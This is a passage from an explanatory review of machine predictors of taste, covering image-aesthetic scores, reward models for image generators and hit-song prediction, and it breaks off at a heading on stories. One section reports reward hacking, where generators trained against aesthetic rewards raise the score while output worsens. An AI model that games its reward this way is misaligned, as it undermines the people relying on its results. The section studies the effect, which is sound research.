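Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, compared people with three large language models that accept images: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These were leading models in mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The human ratings came from an earlier study in which 511 people each rated 18 photographs from a set of 347 taken from PARA. The models rated the same photographs for beauty on the same nine-point scale. Their ratings averaged about 1.4 points higher than people's, but otherwise rose and fell with the human average.

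Abe and colleagues fitted one model to the average human rating and another to the average AI rating, using PARA's marks for each photograph as inputs. A SHAP analysis found that "content preference" was the most important input in both models, followed by willingness to share the picture. Composition, light and colour mattered less. People and AI appear to give weight to similar things, but the two leading inputs are nearly ratings themselves. A photographer who learns that people find a photograph beautiful when they like its content still does not know what to change. The analysis is also correlational, so it does not show that the language models rely on any of these features.

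Liu and Wagemans also used PARA, but in their model composition had the largest weight and content preference had only a minor one. Abe and colleagues used people's marks as inputs, whereas Liu and Wagemans used directions in an embedding that stand in for those marks. The ratings also came from different people. Even so, the contrast shows that the weights of named features can differ greatly depending on how researchers measure those features.

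People and AI models differed more in their reported reactions to the pictures. In both, higher beauty ratings were associated with more joy and satisfaction and less disgust. Awe was strongly associated with beauty in all three models but not significantly in people. For more beautiful pictures, people reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen, while the models' answers mostly indicated weaker sensations in the hands and feet. The models have no bodies, and Abe and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to stop them from implying otherwise may have affected the answers. Even when a model's ratings match people's average ratings, its reported emotions and sensations can differ from theirs.

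### One person's taste

Average ratings hide the individual preferences that O'Doherty described. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tried to capture those preferences in words. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A language model then interviewed them, asking 35 questions about their tastes, such as which subjects they like, which pictures give them goosebumps and what they avoid.

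The system turns the interview into a predictor as follows:

1. A language model reads the analysis of the interview, looks at photographs that the current predictor gets badly wrong, and proposes new features. Each feature is a short description in words.
2. Another model marks every photograph from 0 to 4 for how well the description fits.
3. The system keeps features that apply to enough pictures and correlate with the person's ratings, and repeats the process.
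4. A final model combines these marks with the prediction of an ordinary image network, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the same person's ratings.

The researchers repeated the procedure without the interviews and also without the image network. The table gives the average error, in rating points, of the best version of each predictor on 45 new photographs per person.

| Predictor | With interviews | Without interviews |
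|---|---|---|
| Described features alone | 0.607 | 0.598 |
| Described features and image network | 0.549 | 0.552 |

The image network alone had an error of 0.561, so the described features alone were 7% to 8% worse than a network without named features. That is fairly close for a predictor whose inputs all have descriptions. Adding the described features to the network reduced its error by 2%. Abe and colleagues say the interviews were crucial, because the combined system was significantly better than the network only when it used them. But the interviews changed the combined system's error by just 0.003 points, and the described features alone did slightly better without them. Most of the useful descriptions seem to have come from the person's ratings, not from what the person said about their taste.

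The gain was larger for photographs that a person had given the top mark of 5, where the average error fell by 21%. This fits the idea that personal meaning matters most for favourite pictures. However, there were only 59 of these ratings. Predictors also usually underestimate top marks, so a system that simply gave more high scores would do better on these photographs too.

The combined system also predicted a participant's ratings more accurately than other people who had studied 255 of that participant's ratings and a summary of the interview. Those people's guesses leaned towards their own tastes. The system's error was even smaller than the average difference between participants' original ratings and the ones they gave more than two weeks later. This doesn't show that the system knew their taste better than they did, because both sets of ratings can vary randomly. Suppose each rating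 is a stable preference plus a random variation with standard deviation σ. The difference between two ratings of the same picture then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. A predictor that knew the stable preference exactly would have an error of only σ, so a real predictor can misjudge the preference by nearly σ and still come closer to the first rating than the second rating does. The random variation also limits how accurate any predictor can be. Part of what neither the descriptions nor the network could predict is therefore people changing their minds, which no feature, named or unnamed, would account for.

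## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as a filter and as a training target

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit founded in 2021 to produce free datasets for machine learning. Unlike most aesthetic predictors, it is used outside research papers. It helped select the pictures on which Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was first trained, and researchers also use its scores to compare and train generators. Any bias in the scores can therefore affect the pictures people make with these generators.

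### A weighted sum of CLIP numbers

The model in Schuhmann's *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022) predicts how much people would say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. CLIP turns the image into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a small network with only linear layers converts these into a score. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, like the full score in Liu and Wagemans's method. Schuhmann also tried nonlinear networks, some of which had slightly lower errors, but he chose the linear one because he preferred how it ranked LAION's images.

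LAION scored 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or more, and the team behind Stable Diffusion trained the model's first version on those. 625,000 images, roughly one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or more.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the ratings through code repositories, a dataset paper and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann describes the work. It counts 428,632 rated images from three sources.

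| Source | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA, photographs from a contest website | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography site, 2002 to 2012 |
| SAC, AI-generated images | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos, images of logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

A score in AVA averages the opinions of about 200 people, whereas most scores in the other two sources are one person's opinion. But AVA's voters judged photographs as entries in themed contests, and entries in contests on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. The predictor has no information about the theme, so it may have learned to give gloomy pictures low scores in general.

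### Which pictures pass

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on two art collections to find works that scored 6.5 or more, a threshold that researchers often use for high quality. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 reached it. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. No images from the museum's Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian departments, or from its department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, reached the threshold. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", meaning that the scores reflect white, western taste.

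Scores by museum department suggest that the type of object matters at least as much as the culture. European sculpture and decorative arts did no better, with only one of 37,709 images passing. Their median score of 4.72 is almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest median, at 4.29. These departments contain many photographs of vessels, statues and ornaments, which look very different from painted scenes. Taylor and colleagues accept that a bias towards flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern. Whatever the cause, a strict filter leaves a training set with almost no art from cultures that the museum represents mainly through objects.

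The second collection, WikiArt, avoids this problem because it consists of 81,444 works of visual art, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored 6.5 or more.

| Works | Number | Scored 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 | 4.9% |
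| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 97% |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 | 99% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 0.1% |

Cortès and Blanchard both painted Paris streets, often at dusk or in the rain, with lamplight and lit shop windows reflected on wet pavements. If all their works count as cityscapes, they account for 376 of the 539 cityscapes that passed, and the pass rate for the other cityscapes is 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. The high pass rate for cityscapes may therefore be largely due to two painters who worked in a very similar way. Nobody knows whether the street, the perspective or the glow of the lamps raises their scores.

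These figures are also for a much stricter filter than the one used for Stable Diffusion, which had a threshold of 5. Picasso's median score is 5.51, so more than half of his works in the collection would have passed that threshold. Abstract paintings have a median of 4.94, so slightly more than half of them would have been removed.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of aesthetic quality. That fits the low scores of cubist and abstract work. It fits less well with the high scores of Hokusai's prints, which do not look like photographs, or with the pass rate for impressionist paintings, which at 4.9% was close to the 5.9% for realist ones. Describing the predictor as a measure of whether an image shows a recognisable scene in a conventional style would fit more of the results.

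In LAION's own collection, the researchers compared captions instead of art styles. For each word they calculated

PMI = log(share of top-scoring images with the word in the caption ÷ share of all images with it)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is above zero when a word appears more often among the top scorers than chance would predict. Among the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI. Images with captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than average to pass the filter. However, captions describe images only roughly. Captions that mention women may more often belong to posed portraits, in which case lighting and composition could explain part of the difference.

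### Tracing the taste to the raters

About 60% of the training images are photographs that competed for votes on a photography website. A model fitted to those votes may well favour sharp, well-lit scenes and conventional portraits. According to SAC's documentation, its volunteers were mostly western and their feedback would lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of SAC's ratings. Schuhmann then chose the model and the mix of data by eye.

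This account is plausible, but Taylor and colleagues did not retrain the predictor on different raters. Some of the pattern may come from CLIP, which determines what information the weighted sum can use. A fairly easy test would be to fit the same sum to each of the three sources separately and score WikiArt again. If only the version fitted to contest photographs scored Cortès far above Picasso, there would be much stronger evidence that the contest raters' preferences explain the pattern.

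### What happens when someone edits the pixels

The audit compared existing works by subject, style and caption. It did not change the colour or texture of any picture, so it cannot rule out that the predictor relies on low-level features. Paintings by Cortès differ from those by Picasso in almost every measurable way, so a predictor that responded mainly to warm light and soft edges could produce the same ranking as one that responded to street scenes.

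In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened the skin in 210 real photographs of faces by 5, 10 or 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. The LAION score was near its highest for the unedited photographs and fell when the skin was made either lighter or darker. It fell about as much when Xu applied the same shifts to everything except the skin, so skin colour itself does not seem to be the cause. The predictor therefore relies on lightness, though Xu's index of the penalty was only 0.074 on a score trained on ratings from 1 to 10.

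The scores rise and fall, so the predictor does not simply favor bright or dark pictures. Because its final step is a weighted sum, this pattern must come from how CLIP encodes the edited photographs. Xu interprets it as a preference for fidelity to the original. But the model is never given the original, so it must be responding to something in the edited picture itself, perhaps an unnatural relation between the altered area and its surroundings. People could look at pairs of these photographs and try to describe this feature.

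On 54 AI-generated pictures of people, the LAION score rose as the skin became darker and fell as it became lighter. On real photographs, this tendency reversed and was more than six times weaker. The same low-level edit can therefore have opposite effects in two collections, so a result from AI images may be wrong for photographs.

High-level features also matter, more clearly in models trained on people's choices between AI images. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used an editing network to strengthen or weaken each of 40 facial attributes in 100 photographs. For four of the five preference models they tested, "attractive" correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. The LAION predictor showed no clear pattern, and its strongest correlation was 0.37, with blond hair. Editing "attractive" probably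 also changes age and make-up, so the name may cover several features.

People in the same study behaved like the preference models. Forty-seven participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real faces, they tended to rank those they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about image fidelity. Attractiveness seems to have influenced a judgement that was supposed to be about something else, as the position of the stockings did in Nisbett and Wilson's shops. The preference models may have learned this tendency from people.

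### From judging pictures to making them

A reward model predicts human preference, and developers use its score as the target when they train another model. PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) are reward models that learned from people's choices among AI-generated images for the same prompt. The LAION predictor learned from ratings of single images and ignores the prompt, but researchers also use it as a reward model.

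The generators in these experiments are mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture appears. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise

J = average of r(image, prompt)

where r is the reward and the average covers many prompts and many starting patterns of noise. There are two main ways to do this:

- In reinforcement learning, the generator produces a batch of pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used this method.
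- In direct fine-tuning, the program calculates how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the score, and moves every weight in the direction that raises it. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, found this more than 200 times faster for the LAION score.

Both groups trained Stable Diffusion to raise the LAION score on prompts that named 45 common animals. Black and colleagues found that training turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings. Clark and colleagues report that the original code for that experiment had a bug in its aesthetic reward, but their own results also suggest that the score favours artistic images. When they searched for prompts that raised the score without training the model, the best one described a beautiful oil painting with cinematic lighting and "golden hour light".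 This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the predictor measures photorealism.

Clark and colleagues' pictures improved at first. As training went on, the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring image each time. This is an example of reward hacking, in which training against an imperfect measure raises the score while the results get worse by the standard it was meant to represent. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports a similar result from adjusting the starting noise instead of the generator. The LAION score kept rising while the HPS and ImageReward scores, which were not used in the optimisation, kept falling.

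Training image models on different reward models produces different visual styles. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that training on HPS favoured bright, detailed and vivid results, while training on PickScore favoured dim, simple and muted ones. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) looked for the cause in the human choices used to train the two reward models. It had GPT-4 rate the brightness, composition and colour of 1,000 pairs of winning and losing images from each training set. The differences matched the tendencies of the two reward models, so these low-level tendencies can be described in words and probably came from people's choices.

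A reward can also conflict with the user's request. *Position* (2025) reports that reward models gave low scores to images that faithfully followed prompts for unbeautiful pictures. Mannering and colleagues found that generators tuned to preferences could override a request for an unattractive face.

### Over-saturated pictures and distorted rackets

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. One was HPS, another used an object detector to check for the things named in the prompt, and a third used a language model to judge whether the picture matched the prompt. Another run combined HPS with the object detector.

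Training on HPS first produced striking colours, then over-saturated, unrealistic pictures. The LAION score rose with HPS during this training, so it would not have revealed the problem. The other two rewards produced simpler pictures centred on the requested objects. Under every reward, the researchers found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects, including a human body with a bear's head.

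They then tested whether reward models can detect such faults. They used 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, in which people had identified one image as free of artifacts and the other as flawed. A reward model got one point for scoring the artifact-free image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward model | Flawless picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
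|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward, the proposed remedy | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing would usually give between 87 and 115 correct answers, so HPS is indistinguishable from guessing. The LAION score does a little worse than that, which suggests that it tends to be higher for the flawed pictures in this set. The flaws themselves may not be the reason, because the pictures in a pair are separate images, not edits of one another, and the flawed one may also have had richer colour or a busier scene.

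HPS does much better on ordinary comparisons, predicting which of two images people preferred 73% of the time in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A model can evidently be useful for ranking typical pictures even if it does almost nothing to screen out those with extra limbs.

ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' remedy, prompts an existing language model that accepts images to judge whether a picture contains artifacts. Its score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers did not retrain the model. They started with a simple question and used a program to revise the wording based on the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled samples, keeping the versions that worked best. One resulting prompt mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate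 artistic styles. People can read this prompt, but it doesn't show how the model applies it to a particular picture.

The 80% may be too high for new images, because it is unclear from the description whether some of the samples used to tune the prompt were also in the test pairs. The results of adding the remedy to training are a better guide. The researchers had GPT-4o judge the pictures on scales where higher is better.

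| Generator and reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Janus-Pro, before training | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Larger Janus-Pro, before training | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The remedy improved realism in both generators but lowered aesthetic quality somewhat, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. Training on HPS alone reduced realism in the larger generator but improved it in the smaller one, so its effect on realism depends on the generator's starting point. A language model judged the results, and people might see the trade-off differently.

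### How a small feature comes to dominate

When a predictor ranks existing images, its accuracy depends on the range of pictures that people actually make. A generator can leave that range. Suppose that saturation is measured so that 0 is the usual amount and most pictures lie between −2 and 2, and that quality, which varies independently, has the same spread. In an invented example,

score = quality + 0.2 × saturation

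liking = quality − 0.05 × saturation²

People dislike unusually high or low saturation, but within the normal range this lowers their liking by at most 0.2 points. The score instead increases with saturation. This error hardly matters across ordinary pictures, because the correlation between score and liking is about 0.98 and saturation accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores.

Now suppose that training can improve an average picture's quality by only 1 but can easily raise its saturation to 10. The score rises by 3, with two-thirds of the gain coming from saturation, while liking falls by 4. The predictor gives saturation the same weight as before. Saturation accounts for most of the gain because the generator can change it easily, and liking falls because people's reactions to saturation outside the ordinary range differ from what the predictor learned within it.

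Black and colleagues provide a real example with a reward that contains no learned taste. They rewarded an image generator for producing pictures with a large file size after JPEG compression. Ordinary photographs with large files often contain a lot of detail, such as leaves or fur. The generator eventually produced noise with no recognisable content, which compresses very badly.

Ba and colleagues suggest another reason for the problem. Prompts differ in how high a good picture can score, but many training methods push them all towards the same target. Once a picture for a plain prompt is as good as it can be, the generator can raise its score further only by exploiting errors in the reward. They also argue that rewards less closely linked to human preference are easier to exploit. When they trained a generator on CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt, that score rose by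 7.3% after 400 steps while HPS fell by 2.8%.

### What the distorted pictures cannot tell us

An over-saturated generated image shows that saturation, or something that changes with it, can raise a reward, but not that saturation mattered much when the same model ranked ordinary photographs. In the invented example, someone who looked only at the generator's output would conclude that the predictor mainly measures colour, although colour had very little effect on its original rankings. To learn what affects the ranking of ordinary photographs, researchers have to edit such photographs and keep the changes within the range normally found among them.

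The result also depends on the generator. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, training on HPS made one model's pictures garish because they were already vibrant, but it improved another model's plain pictures. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures that matched prompts such as a bear washing dishes, and the pictures became more cartoon-like although nobody had asked for cartoons. One explanation they offer is that the generator had mostly learned such scenes from illustrations.

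The distorted objects are weaker evidence than the colours. Hong and colleagues found that none of the ordinary rewards meaningfully improved the ArtifactReward score during training. So the rewards did not remove distortions, but many of the distortions may have been there before training. The LAION score's 42% comes closer to showing a preference for flawed pictures, but Hong and colleagues did not train any generator on that score.

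People can easily see failures such as excessive colour or a bent racket, unlike changes to an image that are too slight to notice. Developers can also limit the damage before they know which feature is responsible. Clark and colleagues reduced overfitting to HPS, as measured by PickScore, by stopping the training early or by penalising the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. Finishing the training and then scaling down the changes it had made to the generator's weights worked better. Loss of variety was harder to prevent. Randomly switching off as much as 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training did not stop the pictures from becoming more alike, and rewarding differences between pictures made them overly stylised.

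## Hit songs

The image predictors described so far clearly have some predictive power, but researchers have disagreed since 2005 about how well a song's sound alone can predict whether it becomes a hit. The most striking claim, that listeners' heart signals identify hits with 97% accuracy, rests on a faulty test.

### From sound wave to "danceability"

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, often 44,100 per second. A program can use these readings to compute low-level features such as loudness, tempo and spectral shape (how the energy is divided between low and high frequencies). One measure of spectral shape, spectral flatness, is high for a hiss and low for a clear note. Another, brightness, rises with the share of energy in the high frequencies. Listeners can hear both, though few would give flatness as a reason for liking a song.

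"Danceability" is usually the output of another model. For AcousticBrainz, a public database, volunteers run software that computes low-level measurements from their own music. Classifiers trained on songs labelled by experts then use those measurements to estimate the probability that a song is danceable, happy or sung by a woman. A predictor that uses "danceability" therefore relies on whatever the classifier responds to, which may differ from what people mean by the word, as with the "explicit" label on Reddit.

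A network can learn its own features from a spectrogram, a picture of a recording with time running across and frequency running upwards. To make one, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, measures the energy in each frequency band of each frame, and lines up the results. A drum beat appears as a vertical stripe and a held note as a stack of horizontal lines. The network can then look for patterns in this picture much as it does in a photograph. *APEX* (Husain and Herremans, 2026) traces the use of such networks for hit prediction back to 2017.

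### Pachet and Roy's negative result

Researchers have replaced the audio features and networks used in studies from before 2025, but the studies' test designs still matter. In 2005, Dhanaraj and Logan's *Automatic Prediction of Hit Songs* reported results "much better than random" using the sound and lyrics of 1,700 songs. Companies were already selling advice based on "hit song science".

Pachet and Roy (2008), in *Hit Song Science is Not yet a Science*, tested the idea on 32,978 songs. Trained listeners had spent about six minutes on each song, choosing from hundreds of labels for style, instruments, mood and so on. Three of the labels recorded low, medium or high popularity, based on sources such as charts and histories of music. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on three sets of features:

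- 98 generic audio numbers, which were the averages and variances of 49 measurements over frames of about a twentieth of a second
- 98 numbers from Sony's own software, which measured musical properties such as the proportion of percussive sounds
- the listeners' other 629 labels

They scored each classifier with the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of songs given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of deserving songs that get it):

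F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated F for songs with the label and for those without it, and kept the lower figure. One baseline assigned labels at random, in proportion to their true frequencies. Another used only how often each letter appeared in the song's title.

| Features | Low popularity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic audio | 36% | 36% | 4% |
| Sony's audio | 35% | 34% | 3% |
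| Listeners' labels | 41% | 37% | 3% |
| Letters in the title | 32% | 28% | 3% |
| Random guessing | 27% | 22% | 3% |

The letters beat random guessing by five or six points for low and medium popularity, so a small gain over guessing means little. One possible reason for the gain is that the classifiers learned from sets in which half the songs had the label, so they would assign it more often than the random guesser did. For an uncommon label, that alone can raise F. The audio features beat the letters by only three to eight points, and none of the features identified the most popular songs. By contrast, Sony's features scored 48% for "nostalgic mood", against 6% for guessing, so the method could learn some subjective labels.

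Pachet and Roy concluded that these features hardly predict popularity, but they left open whether better ones might. The averages and variances in their generic features stay the same if someone shuffles the frames of a song, so they cannot represent a melody or the moment a chorus begins.

### Sound and fame in the British charts

In *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs*, Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues (2018) got a more positive result from more than 500,000 songs released in the UK between 1985 and 2015. They counted a song as a success if it reached the top 100, which fewer than 4% did. The inputs were 18 AcousticBrainz labels for properties such as mood, voice, danceability and genre. Successful songs tended to be happier, brighter and more danceable than the rest, even though songs in general were becoming sadder.

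The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on songs from 2013. They tested it on 526 songs that charted in 2014 and 526 that did not, so random guessing would be right half the time. The model was right 74% of the time. Adding a feature for whether the artist had charted in the previous five years raised accuracy to 85%.

An artist's fame is a strong predictor of whether a song charts, even without data on how the song sounds. Depending on the year, artists with a recent hit made 51% to 68% of the songs that charted but at most 2% of those that didn't. On a balanced test set, a rule that predicted hits only for those artists would be right roughly 75% to 84% of the time. Adding data on sound may improve accuracy by only a few percentage points. But as with a photographer's followers, some artists may have become famous because of how their songs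 sound.

The 74% may also reflect influences other than listeners' taste. The unsuccessful songs included album tracks, which record companies may never have promoted, and many came from genres that rarely chart, such as classical music and jazz. But some differences persisted within genres. Successful rock songs, for example, were happier and more danceable than other rock songs.

An accuracy of 74% on a balanced test set would not help a record company much either. In the full 2014 data, 526 songs charted and 13,592 did not. If the model were 74% accurate on both groups, it would correctly predict about 390 hits but also label about 3,530 other songs as hits, so only about one in ten of its predicted hits would chart.

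Listeners influence each other, which is one reason any such predictor has limited accuracy. Interiano and colleagues cite an experiment with an artificial music market in which the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

### Heart signals and 97% accuracy

Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, predicted hits from listeners' physiological responses instead of from the songs themselves. Thirty-three people wore heart sensors while listening to 24 recent songs chosen by a streaming service. Thirteen were hits, with more than 700,000 streams each, and eleven were flops.

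A commercial platform converted the heart data into "immersion", which the researchers describe as a combination of attention and emotional response. They averaged immersion across listeners and gave their model two numbers per song: average immersion and "retreat", the sum of the lowest 20% of immersion. They called these neural measures, although the sensors recorded only heart activity.

Listeners said they liked unfamiliar hits and flops almost equally, rating them 4.49 and 4.48 out of 10. Average immersion was slightly higher for hits, at 4.17 compared with 4.10. Paul Zak, one of the researchers, says of the signal that "this information is not open to our conscious awareness" (PsyPost, *Scientists use AI and unconscious brain activity to identify hit songs*, 2023). If that were right, the predictor would be using something people cannot report.

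An ordinary logistic regression, which fits a simple boundary between hits and flops, classified 70% of the songs correctly. Calling every song a hit would have been right 54% of the time, so the model got about four more songs right. The researchers had no other songs to check this result on.

Merritt and colleagues had only 24 songs, too few for machine learning, so they used a program to generate 10,000 synthetic examples by sampling from the joint distribution of the original data. They trained a combination of models on half of these examples and tested it on the other half, where it was 97.2% accurate. It also classified 23 of the 24 original songs correctly. Scientific American's *Here’s How AI Can Predict Hit Songs With Frightening Accuracy* repeated the 97% figure and described it as much higher than any earlier approach had achieved.

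Researchers at Princeton University traced the fault to data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Both halves of the synthetic data came from the same 24 songs, so the test contained no new songs. When the researchers corrected the error and used the original data, accuracy was "little better than random". They also found that a model could reach 100% accuracy on the synthetic data.

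### Copies on both sides of the split

A small example shows how the error works. Four hypothetical songs each have one heart reading, and a coin toss decides which are hits, so the readings contain no information about success. The predictor gives each song the label of the song with the closest reading.

| Song | Reading | Label | Closest other song | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.10 | Hit | B | Flop, wrong |
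| B | 4.14 | Flop | C | Flop, right |
| C | 4.15 | Flop | B | Flop, right |
| D | 4.19 | Hit | C | Flop, wrong |

The predictor is right half the time when it is tested on each song using the other three as training data. Suppose someone makes 100 copies of each song, changes each reading by at most 0.001, and splits the 400 copies at random into training and test sets. Every song will almost certainly have copies in both sets, so the closest training example to any test copy will be another copy of the same song, and accuracy will be 100%. The predictor would still be right only half the time on average for new songs labelled by coin toss.

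Interpolation can cause the same problem without exact copies. It creates a new example between two real ones with the same label:

new reading = x₁ + t × (x₂ − x₁)

Interpolating between the two hits, A and D, with t = 0.05 gives an artificial hit at 4.10 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 4.1045. If this artificial hit goes into the training set and A goes into the test set, the predictor now gets A right, because A's closest neighbour was made from A.

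The program that Merritt and colleagues used produced more than 400 synthetic examples for every real one, though it did not simply copy songs. Nearly all the weight in their combined model (0.98) went to a method that classifies an example by its nearest neighbours, as in the table, and none went to logistic regression. The researchers took this as a sign that neural responses are nonlinear, but a model that recognises variants of the same 24 songs would produce the same pattern.

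The researchers also tried the method on data from the first minute of each song. It identified 82% of the synthetic hits, which is the widely quoted figure. On the 24 real songs, it was right 66% of the time, the same as logistic regression.

The researchers appear not to have published a reply to the leakage criticism. In the original paper, they argued that repeated splits of the synthetic data, together with the result on the 24 songs, showed no overfitting, but neither check uses new songs. They also acknowledged that they had no outside sample and that the model "might have overfitted the data".

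The immersion measure also needs further validation, the neuroscientist Stefan Koelsch says in Scientific American's *Can Your Body’s Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?*. The article reports that the study does not explain how the platform calculates immersion. It also reports that Zak co-founded the company behind the platform and had not responded to questions about criticisms by publication. The small difference in immersion between hits and flops may still be real, but it needs testing on other songs.

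The remedy for leakage is to split the data first and keep everything derived from one song on the same side of the split. *Known Music, Unknown Response* (2026), a study of listeners' arousal, assigns whole songs to the training or test set because neighbouring excerpts overlap and share much of their content.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Prediction of Spotify Chart Success Using Audio and Streaming Features* (Cabansag and Ntegeka, 2025) reports about 97% accuracy on 14,639 songs from Spotify's US charts. The inputs included stream counts and earlier chart positions, which are themselves measures of success. The paper reports that models without those inputs "retained predictive power", which is a much weaker claim than 97% accuracy.

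*Predicting Hit Songs Using Audio and Visual Features* (Tu, 2025) reports 82% accuracy in separating popular from unpopular songs on YouTube. Adding visual features to the audio raised accuracy by an average of 9% across the models. The visual features may help because viewers enjoy well-made videos, but an expensive-looking video can also indicate a famous artist or a large promotion budget.

AI-generated music offers a better test of sound alone, because most of it has no famous artist or record company behind it. Husain and Herremans trained a network on more than 211,000 songs from the generators Suno and Udio. Its input was an embedding from MERT, a network trained on music without human labels. Its predictions for about 25,000 other songs correlated at 0.35 with a score based on streams and 0.41 with one based on likes.

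Those correlations correspond to about 12% and 17% of the variance. Given how the researchers constructed the scores, always guessing the average would produce a mean squared error of about 793, while the network's error was roughly 700 for streams and 660 for likes. So the sound carries a modest signal. The researchers split the data by song and do not report keeping each user's songs on the same side of the split, so the network may also have learned the styles of popular users.

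They then used the network's scores to predict which of two songs people preferred in 1,259 comparisons. The songs came from eleven generators whose songs were not in the network's training data. The best classifier built on those scores had an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It did better on instrumental pieces (0.69) than on songs with vocals (0.56).

In *Predicting Audio Popularity*, El Hadi, Elbari and colleagues (2026) compared named audio features with an embedding whose dimensions have no names. They sorted about 18,000 short music clips from Freesound, an audio-sharing site, into three classes by downloads and four by rating. They balanced the classes by interpolation, but only in the training set. The scores are F-measures for the best model with each input, and random guessing would score about 0.33 for downloads.

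| Input | Downloads | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as category, tags and age of the file | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Freesound's 47 audio features | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 88 audio features designed for speech | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| MERT embedding | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The metadata may have an unfair advantage in predicting downloads, because they include comments, which accumulate as more people find a clip. For ratings, the audio features did better. One of the most influential was "warmth", which is associated with strong low frequencies and which listeners can hear. The embedding did worst on both outcomes, so this comparison shows no sign of a powerful signal that only a network can detect. It doesn't settle how useful MERT is, however, because El Hadi and colleagues used only its final layer, whereas Husain and Herremans combined four layers.

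The signals that survive these tests are modest, and where researchers have looked for their source, they have mostly found familiar properties of the music or its context. Researchers need to show that listeners' heartbeats contain a hidden signal before asking whether people could understand it. A fairly cheap test would be to run the 2023 model, unchanged, on new listeners hearing 100 new songs, half of them hits. Guessing would usually get between 40 and 60 right. A model that was really 97% accurate would get nearly all of them right, and even one that was 70% accurate would usually do clearly better than guessing.

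## Stories judged by language models

Readers can see and count the words in a story, so finding out what a predictor of success relies on should be easier for stories than for songs or photographs. It was fairly easy with early predictors, which counted words and phrases. Large language models have made it harder. They can grade any text and give reasons for the grade, but those reasons may not describe what raised or lowered it.

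### Counting words in novels

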